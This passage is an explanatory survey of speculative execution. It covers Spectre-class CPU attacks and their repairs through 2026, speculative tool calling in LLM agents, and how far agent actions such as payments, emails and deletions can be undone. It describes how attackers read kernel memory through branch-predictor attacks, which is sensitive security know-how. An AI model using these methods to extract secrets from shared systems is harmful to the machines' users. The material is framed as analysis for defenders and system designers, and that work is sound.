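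A third option is to partition the cache so that the attacker's program can't detect what the victim's program has loaded. MIT News' *Defending against Spectre and Meltdown attacks* describes DAWG, a 2018 proposal of this kind. Its designers said it gave stronger guarantees than Intel's existing approach.

These designs have drawbacks too. Delaying a read loses some of the time that speculation would have saved, and confining a program to part of the cache leaves less room for its data. The designs also require new chips, and *SoK* excludes them from its survey because hardware takes a long time to design and replace.

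These designs also have to cover traces outside the data cache, such as in an instruction cache if the secret determines which instructions the processor fetches. A design that hides one trace may miss another. *Defenseless*, from the University of Virginia's UVA Today, reports attacks that use traces from an early stage of speculation. It states that all current Spectre defences are useless against these attacks because those defences act later. That claim is too broad, since moving a secret to another process doesn't depend on catching speculation at any particular stage.

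### Protecting the branch predictor

Most deployed defences against variant 2 are meant to stop one program from influencing predictions in another. Some clear the predictor or fill it with harmless entries. Others separate its entries, so that those created by an ordinary program don't affect predictions in the kernel.

Trujillo and Yan trace a long series of such repairs. After the Retbleed attack, AMD changed how the kernel performs returns. The Inception attack broke that defence, and AMD replaced it with Safe RET. Intel introduced Enhanced IBRS, which automatically separates predictions for the kernel from those for ordinary programs. A program could still influence the kernel's predictions through Branch History Injection, so Intel added further controls.

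In May 2025, *Training Solo*, a paper from the Amsterdam research group VUSec, showed that this separation would not be enough even if it worked perfectly, because kernel code can train the predictor for other kernel code. VUSec read kernel memory at up to 17 kilobytes per second on recent Intel processors. The problem affects all Intel processors with Enhanced IBRS and some Arm processors. The group also found two hardware flaws that broke the separation.

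Later that month, Intel acknowledged another failure. In *Branch Privilege Injection*, Rüegge, Wikner and Razavi (2025) read kernel memory on fully updated Linux systems across six generations of Intel processors. VMScape followed in September and affects hypervisors, the software that runs virtual machines. The Linux kernel documentation's *VMSCAPE* explains that existing protections took effect when the processor switched between programs, but part of the hypervisor could run without such a switch.

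| Disclosure | Affected processors | Severity out of 10 | Reported slowdown from the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect Target Selection, from Training Solo (May 2025) | Intel Core 9th to 11th generation, Xeon 2nd and 3rd generation | 4.7 or 5.6 | None given |
| Lion Cove flaw, from Training Solo (May 2025) | Intel Lunar Lake and Arrow Lake | 5.6 | None given |
| Branch Privilege Injection (May 2025) | Intel processors with Enhanced IBRS | 5.6 | Up to 2.7 percent |
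| VMScape (September 2025) | AMD Zen 1 to Zen 5, some Hygon processors, several Intel generations from Skylake onwards | None given | About 1 percent |
| TONTOU (August 2026) | AMD Zen 1 to Zen 4, some Intel processors | None given | None given |

Intel has published two severity scores for Indirect Target Selection, both medium. Intel's *2025.1 IPU* (2025) gives 5.6, while its *Advisory Guidance* gives 4.7, as does the Linux kernel documentation's *Indirect Target Selection (ITS)*. The 5.6 score reflects a serious loss of confidentiality, but it is lowered because the attack is complex and the attacker must already be able to run code on the machine.

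CyberInsider's figure of a 2.7 percent slowdown for Branch Privilege Injection comes from lmbench, a set of tests that time small operating system tasks. Intel's *Branch Privilege Injection* (2025) objects that such tests don't resemble real work, and reports that standard benchmarks stayed within their normal variation. Both findings can be true because the tests measure different things. The VMScape figure comes from a news report, Linux Adictos' *VMScape Spectre-BTI*, and describes a typical case. Linux limits that slowdown by clearing the predictor only if the exposed part of the hypervisor is about to run, and skips this step if the virtual machine resumes directly.

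Intel also said in May 2025 that it knew of no real-world exploits of transient execution flaws, though an attack that only reads memory could easily go unnoticed.

### The disclosures of 2026

Trujillo and Yan published an attack in August 2026. They observed that there is always a gap between when a processor cleans its predictor and when it uses it, so an attacker may be able to contaminate the predictor again in between. With AMD's Safe RET, the gap is only two instructions long, according to MIT News' *New type of attack can slip past the defenses*.

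On an AMD Zen 2 machine with the latest defences, researchers read kernel memory at 5.47 bytes per second with about 92 percent accuracy. At that speed, copying a 32-byte key would take about six seconds, with two or three bytes wrong. They also located the file that holds the system's password hashes in five of ten attempts, which took 18 minutes on average. The Hacker News reports that the attacker needs no special privileges but must run code on the machine, so the risk is mainly to shared systems.

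AMD's *Safe RET Interrupt Vulnerability* (2026) attributes the problem to the way Linux implements Safe RET, and MIT News reports that a patch is available through operating system updates. Intel confirmed the behaviour but told Trujillo and Yan that it didn't consider a repair necessary, because practical exploitation "depends on many factors". Arm classed the attack as "passive leakage", which it does not actively protect against. A stricter repair that kept other code from running in the gap would probably slow the processor too much.

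Other disclosures that year added to the list of processors known to be affected. SC Media's *Spectre vulnerabilities found on commercial RISC-V chips* (2026) reports that researchers demonstrated all the major Spectre variants on processors from SiFive and T-Head. On one T-Head chip, they read Linux kernel memory at 338 bytes per second. Software defences written for Intel and Arm don't transfer directly to these chips, so RISC-V hasn't benefited from the years of repairs to those processors.

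In September, VUSec disclosed Branch Target Reuse, which affects Intel, AMD and Arm processors. Kovacs (2026), in *New Spectre v2 Variant Exposes Intel, AMD, Arm CPUs to Data Leaks*, reports that the attack targets just-in-time compilers, which generate machine code while a program runs. Browsers, language runtimes and operating system kernels contain these compilers.

A leak can also weaken defences unrelated to speculation. Some protections against memory bugs rely on a secret, such as a random offset that hides where code is stored. In *Penetrating Shields*, Na, Emer and Yan (2023) examined 20 memory protection schemes and judged 10 likely to fail if an attacker used speculative execution to learn such secrets. An attacker who bypassed one of these schemes could change what the program does, as well as read its data.

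### Contracts for what speculation may reveal

Arm's answer raises the question of what a processor is guaranteed to keep hidden. An instruction set doesn't specify this, because it defines only a program's results. A hardware-software contract specifies what an attacker may observe while the program runs, including when the processor guesses wrong.

*SoK* builds such a contract from two parts. The execution model defines which instructions may run, for example only those the program really reaches, or also those that follow a mispredicted conditional branch. The leakage model defines what each instruction reveals. In one common leakage model, an attacker sees the direction of every branch and the address of every memory access, but not the values in memory. In a stricter one, which suits a browser or kernel that runs untrusted code, the attacker also sees every value the program loads.

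Let $T(p, s)$ be the full list of observations that the contract allows when program $p$ starts in state $s$. The program is secure under that contract if

$$T(p, s_1) = T(p, s_2)$$

for every pair of starting states $s_1$ and $s_2$ that contain the same public data but may contain different secrets. In other words, changing a secret must not change anything the attacker can see.

Suppose the program handles the request for position 5,000 twice, once with a PIN digit of 7 and once with a digit of 3. If the execution model has no misprediction, the check fails, the program rejects the request, and the two lists are identical. If the model includes misprediction, the first list contains the address of entry 7 and the second contains the address of entry 3. The program therefore passes the contract without misprediction and fails the one with it. A fence after the check would make it pass both,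 because neither read would take place on the wrong path.

A tool can use a test like this to add protection only where the lists differ, instead of at every array access. *SoK* recommends contracts that leave out details such as cache structure. This means assuming a stronger attacker, but a program that passes should then be safe on many different chips.

The guarantee still depends on the chip leaking no more than the contract allows. Training Solo showed that on some Intel processors, direct branches, which have a fixed destination, train predictions for indirect ones. Engineers had assumed they didn't, so a program could have passed a check against a contract based on that assumption and still leaked on a real machine.

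### Why processors still speculate

Stopping speculation would end Spectre, but it would slow processors far more than the recent repairs do. At the average slowdown Shen and colleagues measured for fences, a one-hour job would take almost three and a half hours. A 2.7 percent slowdown would add less than two minutes. The comparison is rough because the first figure comes from a prototype on one IBM machine and the second from small tests on Intel processors, and because putting fences throughout a program isn't quite the same as removing speculation from the processor. But the gap is wide enough to explain why chip makers kept speculation and continued to repair it.

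The benefit of each repair also depends on who can run code on the machine. A cloud provider runs programs from strangers, while a company's isolated server may run only the company's own. Linux therefore lets administrators turn off the repairs for VMScape and Indirect Target Selection. For Indirect Target Selection, they can also keep only the protection that keeps a virtual machine from attacking its host.

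## How do agents run tool calls before they are confirmed?

*Speculate with Memory* (Li, Ye and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of speculation. In action prediction, the runtime guesses the next tool call and launches it early. In observation prediction, it guesses the result of a tool that is still running and lets the model start its next step from that guess. In chained prediction, it guesses the result and then the call that would follow from it.

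All three are harder than predicting a branch. A conditional branch has only two directions, but an agent may have dozens of tools, and many accept any text as input. Li and colleagues had a small model, GPT-4.1-mini, guess the next step in recorded agent runs from six benchmarks. It was right 12.5 to 20.5 percent of the time, compared with more than 90 percent for the P6's branch table. When they gave the model examples from earlier tasks, including its own past mistakes, its best scores on the six benchmarks ranged from 17.4 to 40.0 percent.

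Low accuracy matters less for agents than for processors, because each correct guess can save seconds and the machine would often be idle anyway.

### Guessing the answer to a pending call

Ye and colleagues presented Speculative Actions at ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference. Their scheme treats everything an agent waits for as a call, whether a tool, a language model or a person has to answer it. Suppose the airline assistant has asked for a list of the user's bookings and can't choose its next call until the list arrives. The scheme then works as follows:

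1. While the real call is pending, a faster model guesses the answer, for example that the user has a single booking, for Thursday.
2. For each guess, the runtime works out which call the agent would make next if the guess were right. Here, that call would fetch the details of the Thursday booking.
3. The runtime launches that call and stores the pending result in a cache, labelled with the tool and its inputs.
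4. When the real list arrives, the agent determines its actual next call. If that call is in the cache, the runtime uses the early result, or waits for it to finish. Otherwise it makes the call in the normal way.

The guess only has to lead to the right next call, so getting the ticket price wrong, for instance, would do no harm here.

Ye and colleagues call the scheme lossless, meaning that the agent ends up where it would have without speculation. This assumes that calls that turn out to be unneeded either have "no externally visible side effects" or can be rolled back by the system. They consider the assumption reasonable for web searches, language model queries and email lookups. Read strictly, even a web search fails the first condition, since an abandoned search is still a ghost call.

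### How much time guessing can save

For a long run, Ye and colleagues give the fraction of time saved as

$$\frac{p(k)}{1+p(k)} \times \frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}, \qquad p(k) = 1-(1-p)^k$$

The runtime follows $k$ guesses at once, and $p$ is the chance that a given guess leads to the right next call. If the guesses are independent, $p(k)$ is the chance that at least one does. Guesses finish at rate $\alpha$ and real calls at rate $\beta$, so a guess takes $1/\alpha$ seconds on average and a real call takes $1/\beta$. If $\alpha = 4\beta$, guessing takes a quarter as long as the call.

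The first factor is the share of steps that get a head start. The scheme makes no new guess during a step that itself started early, so two such steps never follow each other. If $h$ is the share of steps with a head start, then

$$h = p(k)\,(1-h), \qquad \text{so} \qquad h = \frac{p(k)}{1+p(k)}$$

The second factor, the time saved by each head start as a fraction of an average step, equals the chance that the guess arrives before the real answer. The proof assumes exponentially distributed waiting times, so a call that has already run for a while has, on average, as long left as a new one. A guess that arrives first therefore lets the next call start, on average, one step earlier.

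If every guess is correct, $p(k) = 1$ and the first factor is one half. If guessing is instant, the second factor approaches 1. The scheme can therefore save at most 50 percent.

Now suppose that each guess is right half the time and $\alpha = 4\beta$. With one guess, the saving is

$$\frac{0.5}{1.5} \times \frac{4}{5} \approx 27\%$$

With three guesses, $p(3) = 1 - 0.5^3 = 0.875$, and the saving is

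$$\frac{0.875}{1.875} \times \frac{4}{5} \approx 37\%$$

According to a companion formula, one guess adds 40 percent to the cost in tokens, the units of text that model providers charge for. Three guesses add 123 percent if they lead to three different calls.

The time savings are overstated, however, because the proof leaves out a wait. It treats two steps as finished once the second call returns, but the runtime must also wait for the first call's real answer to check the guess. If the first call takes ten seconds and the second takes two, both steps together need at least ten seconds, even if the guess is instant and correct. If waiting times are exponentially distributed, including this wait halves the saving, so the ceiling falls from 50 to 25 percent and the two examples fall to about 13 and 19 percent. The 50 percent ceiling still holds if every call takes equally long.

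The chess experiment by Ye and colleagues fits the lower figures better. Two copies of GPT-5 with high reasoning effort played each other. While one was thinking, GPT-5 with low reasoning effort guessed its move, and the opponent began working on a reply to each guess. The averages come from five runs of 30 steps. The last two columns assume that guessing takes no time.

| Guesses per move | Moves guessed correctly | Time saved | Saving by the formula | Saving with the extra wait |
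|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31.3% | 11.8% | 23.8% | 11.9% |
| 2 | 41.3% | 15.0% | 29.2% | 14.6% |
| 3 | 54.7% | 19.5% | 35.4% | 17.7% |

The match is probably closer than it should be, since the real guesser took time and thinking times in chess may not follow an exponential distribution. Ye and colleagues also note that a correct guess saves little time if the resulting position is easy to play.

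The other two lossless tests measured accuracy but not time. In simulated retail conversations, the guesser predicted 22 to 38 percent of the calls needed to answer a customer's next message. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several Wikipedia lookups, three guesses included the right call up to 46 percent of the time.

A runtime can also guess several steps ahead, which changes the first factor from $p/(1+p)$ to $p$ and raises the theoretical ceiling to 100 percent. But each further step depends on all the guesses before it, so one wrong guess makes every later step useless.

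### Learning from past runs

Sui and colleagues' system, PASTE, guesses upcoming tool calls from patterns in logs of earlier agent runs, so it doesn't need a model to make the guesses. In coding tasks, for example, a terminal command immediately followed 55 percent of successful file edits, usually to test the change. In web research, the address of the page an agent opened appeared word for word in the preceding search results 95 percent of the time.

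PASTE stores each habit as a pattern with four parts. The context is the sequence of recent tool types and whether each call succeeded. The target is the tool likely to come next. A value-mapping function specifies where to find that tool's input, and a probability gives how often the prediction held in the logs. In one pattern, the context is a successful search, the target is the page-fetching tool, the function picks the first address in the search results, and the probability is 0.9. If that fetch fails, another pattern picks the second address, with a probability of 0.8.

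Because the context leaves out the text of the search, the same pattern works for a question about databases and one about physics. PASTE can copy an address from earlier results, but it can't compose a new search query or a code edit. Sui and colleagues found that calls with copied inputs were generally the slower ones, so there is more time to save on them.

PASTE runs predicted calls only on spare computing capacity and stops them if a call the agent has actually made needs that capacity. If the agent requests a call that is already running, PASTE promotes it. The call continues without a restart, other work can no longer interrupt it, and its result goes into the agent's history. If a page takes five seconds to download and the agent requests it three seconds into the download, the agent waits only two more.

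An operator writes a policy that sets which tools PASTE may run early, and PASTE doesn't assess their safety itself. In the published example, PASTE may speculate only on tools the policy lists. The example allows web searches in full but limits software installation to a dry run, which simulates the installation without carrying it out. If PASTE can predict which tool will be called but not its inputs, it only prepares for the call, for instance by starting the tool's environment.

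Sui and colleagues report that PASTE cut average task completion time by 48.5 percent compared with existing systems. This reduction is surprisingly large, because in their measurements tools took 60 percent of the time in coding tasks, 50 percent in web research and 36 percent in scientific work. PASTE would have to hide nearly all of the tool time to save that much by hiding tool time alone. Some of the gain may come from elsewhere, such as fetching several pages at once instead of one by one.

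The 48.5 percent figure is from the March 2026 version of the paper. *LEAP* (2026), a later paper on agents, cites a paper by the same group and two more authors, titled "Parallelizing tool execution and LLM generation for low-latency agent serving". That paper may be a newer version of this one.

### Asking a smaller model

PASTE needs logs, which a new agent doesn't have. *Optimizing Agentic Language Model Inference via Speculative Tool Calls* (Nichols, Jekel and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that works without logs. The agent's software sends the same prompt to the main model and to a much smaller one. The smaller model answers first, and the software starts the tool call it proposes. If the main model then requests the same call, the software uses the result of the one it already started. This all happens on the developer's side, so the company that hosts the main model doesn't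 have to change anything.

If the main model takes $G$ seconds to write a call and the tool takes $T$ seconds, a normal turn lasts $G + T$. If the smaller model takes $g$ seconds and guesses correctly, the turn lasts

$$\max(G,\; g + T)$$

This formula includes the wait for confirmation, because the turn can't end before the main model has made its choice. With $G = T = 10$ and $g = 1$, a correct guess shortens the turn from 20 seconds to 11. If the tool takes one second, the same guess saves one second out of 11. If it takes 100 seconds, the guess saves nine out of 110. Speculation helps most when the model and the tool take about equally long, and it can at most halve the time.

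In tests with the open model gpt-oss-120b, Nichols and colleagues reduced the time taken by 6 percent with half-second tools and by up to 21 percent with tools that took 2 to 2.5 seconds. Their best small model predicted about 80 percent of calls correctly, a far higher share than in Li and colleagues' tests. The calls were probably easier to predict because the tasks came from a benchmark that gives each prompt its own set of tools. The benchmark describes these tools but doesn't include working versions, so the researchers prepared the outputs in advance and added artificial delays.

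They also paired two commercial models, GPT-5 and the cheaper GPT-5-nano. One guess per turn saved nearly 10 percent of the time and added about 4 percent to the cost. Nine guesses saved only slightly more time but cost 25 to 30 percent as much as the main model's work.

Nichols and colleagues would limit the method to tools that need few resources and are stateless, meaning they don't depend on stored data or change it. Any other tool would need a way to undo the call, which the researchers leave for future work.

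### Asking the model itself

A smaller model may be a good assistant and still make different choices from the main one. Ji, Liu and colleagues call this the speculator–agent gap in *Speculate While You Reason* (2026). They asked several models to predict the next call of an agent based on Qwen3-4B as it worked on airline tasks. A smaller model from the same family got the tool and all its inputs right 25.4 percent of the time. Qwen3-4B itself, asked to skip its reasoning and write the call at once, was right 37.2 percent of the time.

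Bai, Lv and colleagues (2026) turned this idea into a working system in *SPORK*. As soon as the model has produced its first token, the system starts a second copy of the conversation and makes the model write a tool call there immediately, while the model continues reasoning in the original. The second copy takes little time, about 0.35 seconds, because it reuses the computation already done for the shared text.

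Across five benchmarks, the model's early guess named the right tool 74.6 to 99.6 percent of the time. The tool's inputs were much harder to guess. On GAIA, a set of research questions that require web searches, only 7.6 percent of the earliest guesses had exactly the right inputs. The inputs were exactly right in 61.0 percent of guesses made after 80 percent of the reasoning, and in 97.5 percent of those made at the end, when there is almost no waiting time left to save.

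SPORK handles this trade-off with a confidence test. It launches the call if the model assigned every token of the tool's name a probability of at least 0.90. Otherwise, it lets the model reason further and tries again. The test raised the share of tool-using turns that could use an early result from about 22 to 37 percent. The test measures confidence only in the tool's name, so a call can pass with the wrong inputs.

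With the full system, the time within which 95 percent of GAIA questions finished fell by 18 percent, from 131.9 to 108.1 seconds. The median time fell by 10 percent. SPORK speculates only on tools that its operator has marked as read-only.

Bai and colleagues also compared self-prediction with a smaller model on the τ²-Bench customer-service tasks. The smaller model answered about three times as fast but matched the exact inputs only 59.0 percent of the time, compared with 79.2 percent for self-prediction. It also caused 317 unnecessary tool calls, compared with 154. Its extra speed did not help because both methods' guesses usually arrived early enough.

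Training can improve self-prediction further. Ji and colleagues trained a single model both to carry out tasks and to predict its own next call, scoring its predictions against the calls it went on to make. Before training, Qwen3-4B predicted 29.1 percent of its calls exactly, averaged over five benchmarks. Ordinary fine-tuning on examples raised this to 44.1 percent, and their method raised it to 61.2 percent. The agent's task success rate rose slightly, from 26.4 to 27.7 percent.

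### Exact and equivalent matches

Most of these systems reuse an early result only if the tool and every input match what the agent requests. Bai and colleagues considered matching on the tool's name alone, which would have let them reuse far more results. They rejected this because it could silently change what a tool with side effects does.

Exact matching can also reject good work. "Lisbon flights Friday" and "Friday flights to Lisbon" are different inputs, but either search would serve the user. *Trajectory-Level Speculation with Semantic Verification for Tool-Using Agents* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) therefore replaces matching with review. In its system, SpecAgent, a small model works through the task, running read-only calls as it goes, and stops before any action that would change something. A large model then reads the recent steps and judges whether each is reasonable, even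 if it would have chosen differently. The system keeps everything before the first bad step, which the large model replaces.

On the airline tasks of τ²-Bench, SpecAgent matched the large model's success rate of 86.0 percent and took 41 percent as long. On the retail tasks, its success rate was 87.7 percent, compared with 88.6 percent for the large model alone. When Wang and colleagues changed the reviewer to accept only the exact step the large model would have taken, the retail success rate fell to 82.5 percent and computation rose by 70 percent.

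The results were weaker where the small model was less capable. On AutomationBench, a set of long business tasks, the large model alone solved 15.2 percent, the small model alone 6.8 percent and SpecAgent 10.5 percent. Review is not lossless in the sense that Ye and colleagues use, because a bad guess that the large model accepts becomes part of what the agent does, whereas with exact matching a bad guess about a harmless call only wastes work. If the small model picks the morning flight for a user who wanted the evening one, a reviewer might well accept that choice. SpecAgent reduces the danger by holding back changes until after the review, but this only helps if the review catches the mistake.

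Even with exact matching, Yu and colleagues say, PASTE, SPORK and similar systems can safely keep only results without side effects.

### Prototypes and released code

These papers report prototypes and benchmark tests, and none documents a shipped product that runs tool calls on a prediction. PASTE comes closest, since Sui and colleagues connected their prototype to Gemini CLI, Google's open-source coding agent, but this research modification doesn't mean Google offers the feature. Nichols and colleagues also designed a faster version of their method, in which developers send early tool results to the model provider so that the model can continue without a pause. This version needs a new "tool cache" service, which they ask providers to add.

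Microsoft's *SUTRADHARA* reports that in synthetic requests at production scale, tool calls made up 30 to 80 percent of the wait before users saw the first text of an answer. Its system shortens the wait by running tools while the model works, which doesn't have to involve guessing.

One outside test suggests that working code can lack the safeguards in a careful design. Wang and colleagues adapted the customer-service program that Ye and colleagues had released and ran it on τ²-Bench. The program uses one model to imagine the user's next message and another to act on it in the background, with up to five rounds of tool calls. These calls ran in the live test environment, and no filter limited them to read-only tools. The program then added their results to the conversation without checking whether the user's actual message resembled the imagined one. It could therefore change a real record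 in the test database because a model had imagined the user saying "yes, go ahead."

Success fell from 86.0 percent with the large model alone to 72.0 percent on the airline tasks, and from 88.6 to 48.5 percent on the retail tasks. The speculative version was also slower, taking 666 seconds per airline task instead of 305. Wang and colleagues think the unguarded calls plausibly explain part of the drop in success, but they didn't investigate the cause. They add that the result applies to the released program, not the guarded design in the paper.

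## Which actions on the outside world can be undone?

Most of the agent systems described so far limit early execution to read-only calls, because they can't reliably undo any others. But those other calls vary widely in how easily they can be undone. An assistant can restore a file from the trash in a second, but it can't take back an email that Dana has already read.

*The Transaction Concept* (Gray, 1981) sorts a database system's actions into three categories, by whether they need to be undone and whether they can be. An unprotected action, such as writing to a temporary file, does not need to be undone. A protected action, such as changing a record, can be undone, and must be undone if the system abandons the transaction. A real action, such as dispensing cash, cannot be undone, so the system has to defer it until the transaction commits.

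Gray compared a database's log of changes to the string that Theseus unrolled in the Labyrinth so that he could find his way back. A database can use its log to reverse its own changes, but the log doesn't by itself undo actions on the outside world.

### Five kinds of effect

Outside services often offer something between a clean undo and none at all, so an agent's tool calls fit better into five kinds:

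- A read-only call, such as a flight search, leaves the outside system's data as it was.
- A bufferable call can wait inside the runtime until the commit point, because the agent doesn't need its result to continue. The email to Dana is an example.
- A reversible call takes effect immediately, but a later call can restore the earlier state, as when the assistant moves a file to another folder and back.
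- A compensable call takes effect immediately, and a later action can offset it but leaves a residue, as with a refunded charge.
- An irreversible call has an effect that no later action can fully undo.

Atomix, a runtime for agents' tool calls, also treats calls differently according to their class of effect.

Whether an action is bufferable, reversible or irreversible can change over time. An email is bufferable while it waits in the runtime and irreversible once Dana has read it. It also depends on the circumstances, since deleting a file is reversible only if the server keeps a copy. A runtime therefore can't always classify an action by the tool's name.

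Even a reversible change is hard to undo if other people use the same data. Suppose an account holds €100 and an agent takes €50 on a wrong guess. Before the runtime corrects this, another purchase takes €20, which leaves €30. If the runtime restores the old balance of €100, it erases the other purchase. If it adds €50 instead, it gets the correct balance of €80. This is why Gray recommended recording the change rather than the old value. The method works for sums because additions and subtractions give the same total in any order, but Gray wrote that no one knew how far it would generalise. When two people edit the same paragraph, for example, the result can depend on whose edit is applied first.

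### A payment, an email and a deletion

A card payment usually has two steps. The customer's bank first authorises the payment, confirming that the money is available and setting it aside. The seller then collects the money, which is called capture. A runtime could request authorisation for the fare difference speculatively and delay the capture until the user agrees to the new flight. If the user refuses, the seller releases the authorisation and no money has moved, although the user had less to spend in the meantime.

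After the capture, the seller can only offset the payment with a refund, which often takes days and may cost the seller a processing fee. The charge and the refund both stay on the statement by design. Gray notes that accountants never alter the books and instead correct an error by adding a compensating entry, so the record stays complete.

Some email services hold each message for a few seconds after the user presses send, and "undo" cancels it before it leaves. "Recall" tries to remove a delivered message from the recipient's mailbox. It generally works only if both people use the same organisation's mail system, and it can't help if the recipient has already read the message. Once Dana has read the wrong arrival time, she needs a correction, and a recall might only confuse her.

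A deleted file may first go to a trash folder, and the user can restore it until the service empties the folder. After that, a backup may still hold a copy, but without any changes made since the backup. If there is no backup, the file is gone. Even a file that comes back intact may have been missing when someone needed it.

A deletion can also do less than the user expects. In HTTP, the protocol that browsers and web servers use to communicate, a DELETE request asks the server to remove the link between an address and its content, according to the text of the standard reproduced in parlov's *DELETE*. The server might or might not destroy the data itself. An agent that receives a success message therefore doesn't know whether anyone can recover the file, or whether a private document is gone.

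| State of the action | What the runtime can still hold | What can offset it | What stays behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment authorised | The capture | Releasing the authorisation | A period with less money available |
| Payment captured | Nothing | A refund | Two statement entries, a delay and possibly a fee |
| Email waiting to be sent | The whole message | Cancelling it | Nothing outside the sender's system |
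| Email delivered | Nothing | A correction, or sometimes a recall | Whatever the reader learned or did |
| File in the trash | Permanent erasure | Restoring the file | Any harm done while it was missing |
| File erased, backup exists | Nothing | Restoring the backup | The loss of later changes |
| File erased, no backup | Nothing | Recreating the file by hand | The loss of the original |

### Why idempotency isn't safety

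An action is idempotent if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. Let $a(s)$ be the state that action $a$ produces when it starts from state $s$. The action is idempotent if

$$a(a(s)) = a(s)$$

for every state $s$. Deleting a particular booking file is idempotent, because a second request finds nothing left to delete. Charging a card €50 isn't, because a second charge takes another €50.

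Idempotence is useful when a reply gets lost, because a runtime that requests a deletion and gets no reply can repeat the request. But it doesn't make the first request harmless. If the runtime deletes the wrong file, repeating the deletion changes nothing more, but the first deletion has already done the harm. To be harmless the first time, the action would have to satisfy $a(s) = s$, which means it changes nothing at all.

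Every HTTP request names a method, and the standards specify separately which methods are safe, meaning essentially read-only, and which are idempotent.

| Method | Typical use | Safe | Idempotent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GET | Fetch a page | Yes | Yes |
| QUERY | Run a search with detailed filters | Yes | Yes |
| DELETE | Remove an item | No | Yes |
| POST | Submit an order | No | No |

The entries for GET and DELETE come from IANA's *Hypertext Transfer Protocol (HTTP) Method Registry* (2014), the official list. *The HTTP QUERY Method* (Reschke, Snell and Bishop, 2026) defined QUERY in June 2026. Before then, as InfoQ (2026) explains, developers had to fit a search's filters into the web address of a GET request or send them by POST. Software between the user and the server must assume that a POST changes something, so it couldn't tell a complicated search sent by POST from an order.

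A service can also make a payment idempotent. *Distributed Speculative Execution for Resilient Cloud Applications* (Li, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual method, in which the sender attaches a unique ID to each request and the service ignores any request whose ID it has already handled. If a shop's software crashes after charging a customer and then retries with the same ID, the customer pays only once.

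A service can recognize a speculative agent's early call and confirmed call as duplicates only if they share an ID. Suppose the runtime charges €50 on a guess and the model then requests the same charge with a slightly different description. A runtime that requires an exact match would treat the guess as wrong and issue a second charge with a new ID, and the service would accept both. An ID also wouldn't help if the runtime charged the wrong amount, because the service has no way to detect that the payment was unwanted.

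Corrections need to be idempotent too. Gray required this of undo operations because a system might crash halfway through one and have to start it again. If a refund isn't idempotent, retrying it could pay the customer twice.

### Holding output until a guess is confirmed

Rollback gets harder when programs send each other messages. If the sender returns to a state from before it sent a message, the receiver has to go back too, or it will hold a message that the sender has no record of sending. After one failure, rollbacks can spread in this way until the whole system has to restart from the beginning, which Elnozahy and colleagues call the domino effect.

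A customer or a printer can't be rolled back along with the system, so before sending them output, the system must save enough information to recover from a later failure. This is called the output commit problem. Saving that information delays the output and may slow the rest of the system. Some systems save a record of each event before anyone can see its effects, which makes recovery simpler. Others save records in the background, which is faster but makes recovery more complicated.

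Nightingale, Chen and Flinn (2005), in *Speculative Execution in a Distributed File System*, applied a similar rule to guesses. Their system, Speculator, modified the Linux kernel for computers that keep their files on a shared server. Normally, a program that opens a file waits while the computer checks with the server that its local copy is up to date. Speculator instead saves a checkpoint, assumes the copy is current and lets the program continue. If the server reports a newer version, Speculator restores the checkpoint and the program opens the file again.

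In the meantime, the program may try to do something that others could see. Nightingale and colleagues began with a version that stopped the program at every request to the operating system, which was correct but slow. They then relaxed the rule in three ways:

1. Speculator allows requests that change nothing, or that change only state the checkpoint can restore.
2. It allows changes to files if the file system supports rollback. When a program deletes a directory in one such system, for instance, Speculator keeps the directory until the guess is settled, so that it can put it back.
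3. It stores output to the screen or network in a queue, then delivers it if the guess was right and discards it if the guess was wrong.

Everything else still has to wait, including a request to restart the computer. Some reads also have to wait, because reading from certain communication channels removes the data, as with the device queue in Arm's example. If another program reads data that depends on a guess, Speculator either makes that program wait or saves a checkpoint for it too, so that both programs can roll back together.

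In standard file system tests, Speculator made NFS, a widely used network file system, more than twice as fast on a local network. With a 30-millisecond round trip to the server, it was more than 14 times as fast. Holding the output added little delay, because without speculation the program would have waited for the same reply from the server before producing it.

That argument works for a message on a screen, but a queue is less useful for a call that must return a result. Wester, Chen and Flinn (2011), in *Operating System Support for Application-Specific Speculation*, point out that a program waiting for a reply to deferred output stops making progress. An agent would often have this problem. If the email to Dana must include the new booking number, the runtime can't write it until the airline has made the booking, so deferring the booking also delays the email and anything else that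 depends on it.

Wester and colleagues let the application choose to send some output immediately, even though the receiver could not be rolled back. They considered this safe for requests that return data without changing important state on the server, such as HTTP GET. They judged safety by whether a wrong guess would leave anything to undo, which doesn't cover what the request itself might reveal.

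### Speculation between cloud services

The 2026 system libDSE, by Li, Chandramouli and colleagues, speculates across several services at once. One of its test applications books hotels, flights and rental cars. Conventional software of this kind saves the result of each step before it begins the next, so that a crash can't lose a booking or repeat it. If ten steps each take 5 milliseconds to save, the saves add 50 milliseconds to the customer's wait.

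libDSE lets each service pass its result on before saving it, on the assumption that nothing will crash. It adds a label to every message that records which unsaved work the message depends on. If a service crashes and loses that work, libDSE rolls back the services that relied on it, and they discard any messages left over from the abandoned work. The customer and any outside system receive a result only once everything behind it has been saved. Because the services save in parallel, the system was up to about ten times as fast as existing ones on tasks where saving caused most of the delay.

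This is close to what a speculative agent needs, since services can exchange provisional results while outsiders see only confirmed ones. But every participating service must provide functions to save and restore its state. A company can add these to its own software, but an independent airline has little reason to let a stranger's agent roll back its booking system.

libDSE's guess is also much easier than an agent runtime's. Crashes are rare, so libDSE is nearly always right, whereas an agent's runtime has to predict what a model or a user will decide. Li and colleagues expect little benefit for work such as "agentic exploration", where the tasks take far longer than saving their results.

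### Compensating for completed steps

If a system can't hold back a step, it may be able to offset its effects later. Gray's example is a travel agent who books flights, a car and hotel rooms with different companies. Each booking is final as soon as the company accepts it. If the customer then cancels the trip, the travel agent can't erase the bookings and has to cancel them one by one.

Gray suggested that each completed step should record the name and details of the action that would offset it. If the customer cancelled, the system could then run the recorded actions. If no action could offset a step, the system might just send a person the message "Help, I can't handle this".

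*SAGAS* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) develops a similar idea for databases. A database normally hides unfinished work from other users, often by locking the records involved, so a task that takes hours can delay everyone else who needs those records. A saga splits a long task into a sequence of short transactions that commit separately. The database guarantees that either all of them finish or compensating transactions make up for those that finished.

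Suppose a saga changes the Lisbon trip by holding a seat, charging the card and then cancelling the Thursday ticket. If the airline refuses the cancellation, the saga refunds the charge and releases the seat, in that order. Writing $T_i$ for a step and $C_i$ for its compensation, the completed work is

$$T_1,\; T_2,\; C_2,\; C_1$$

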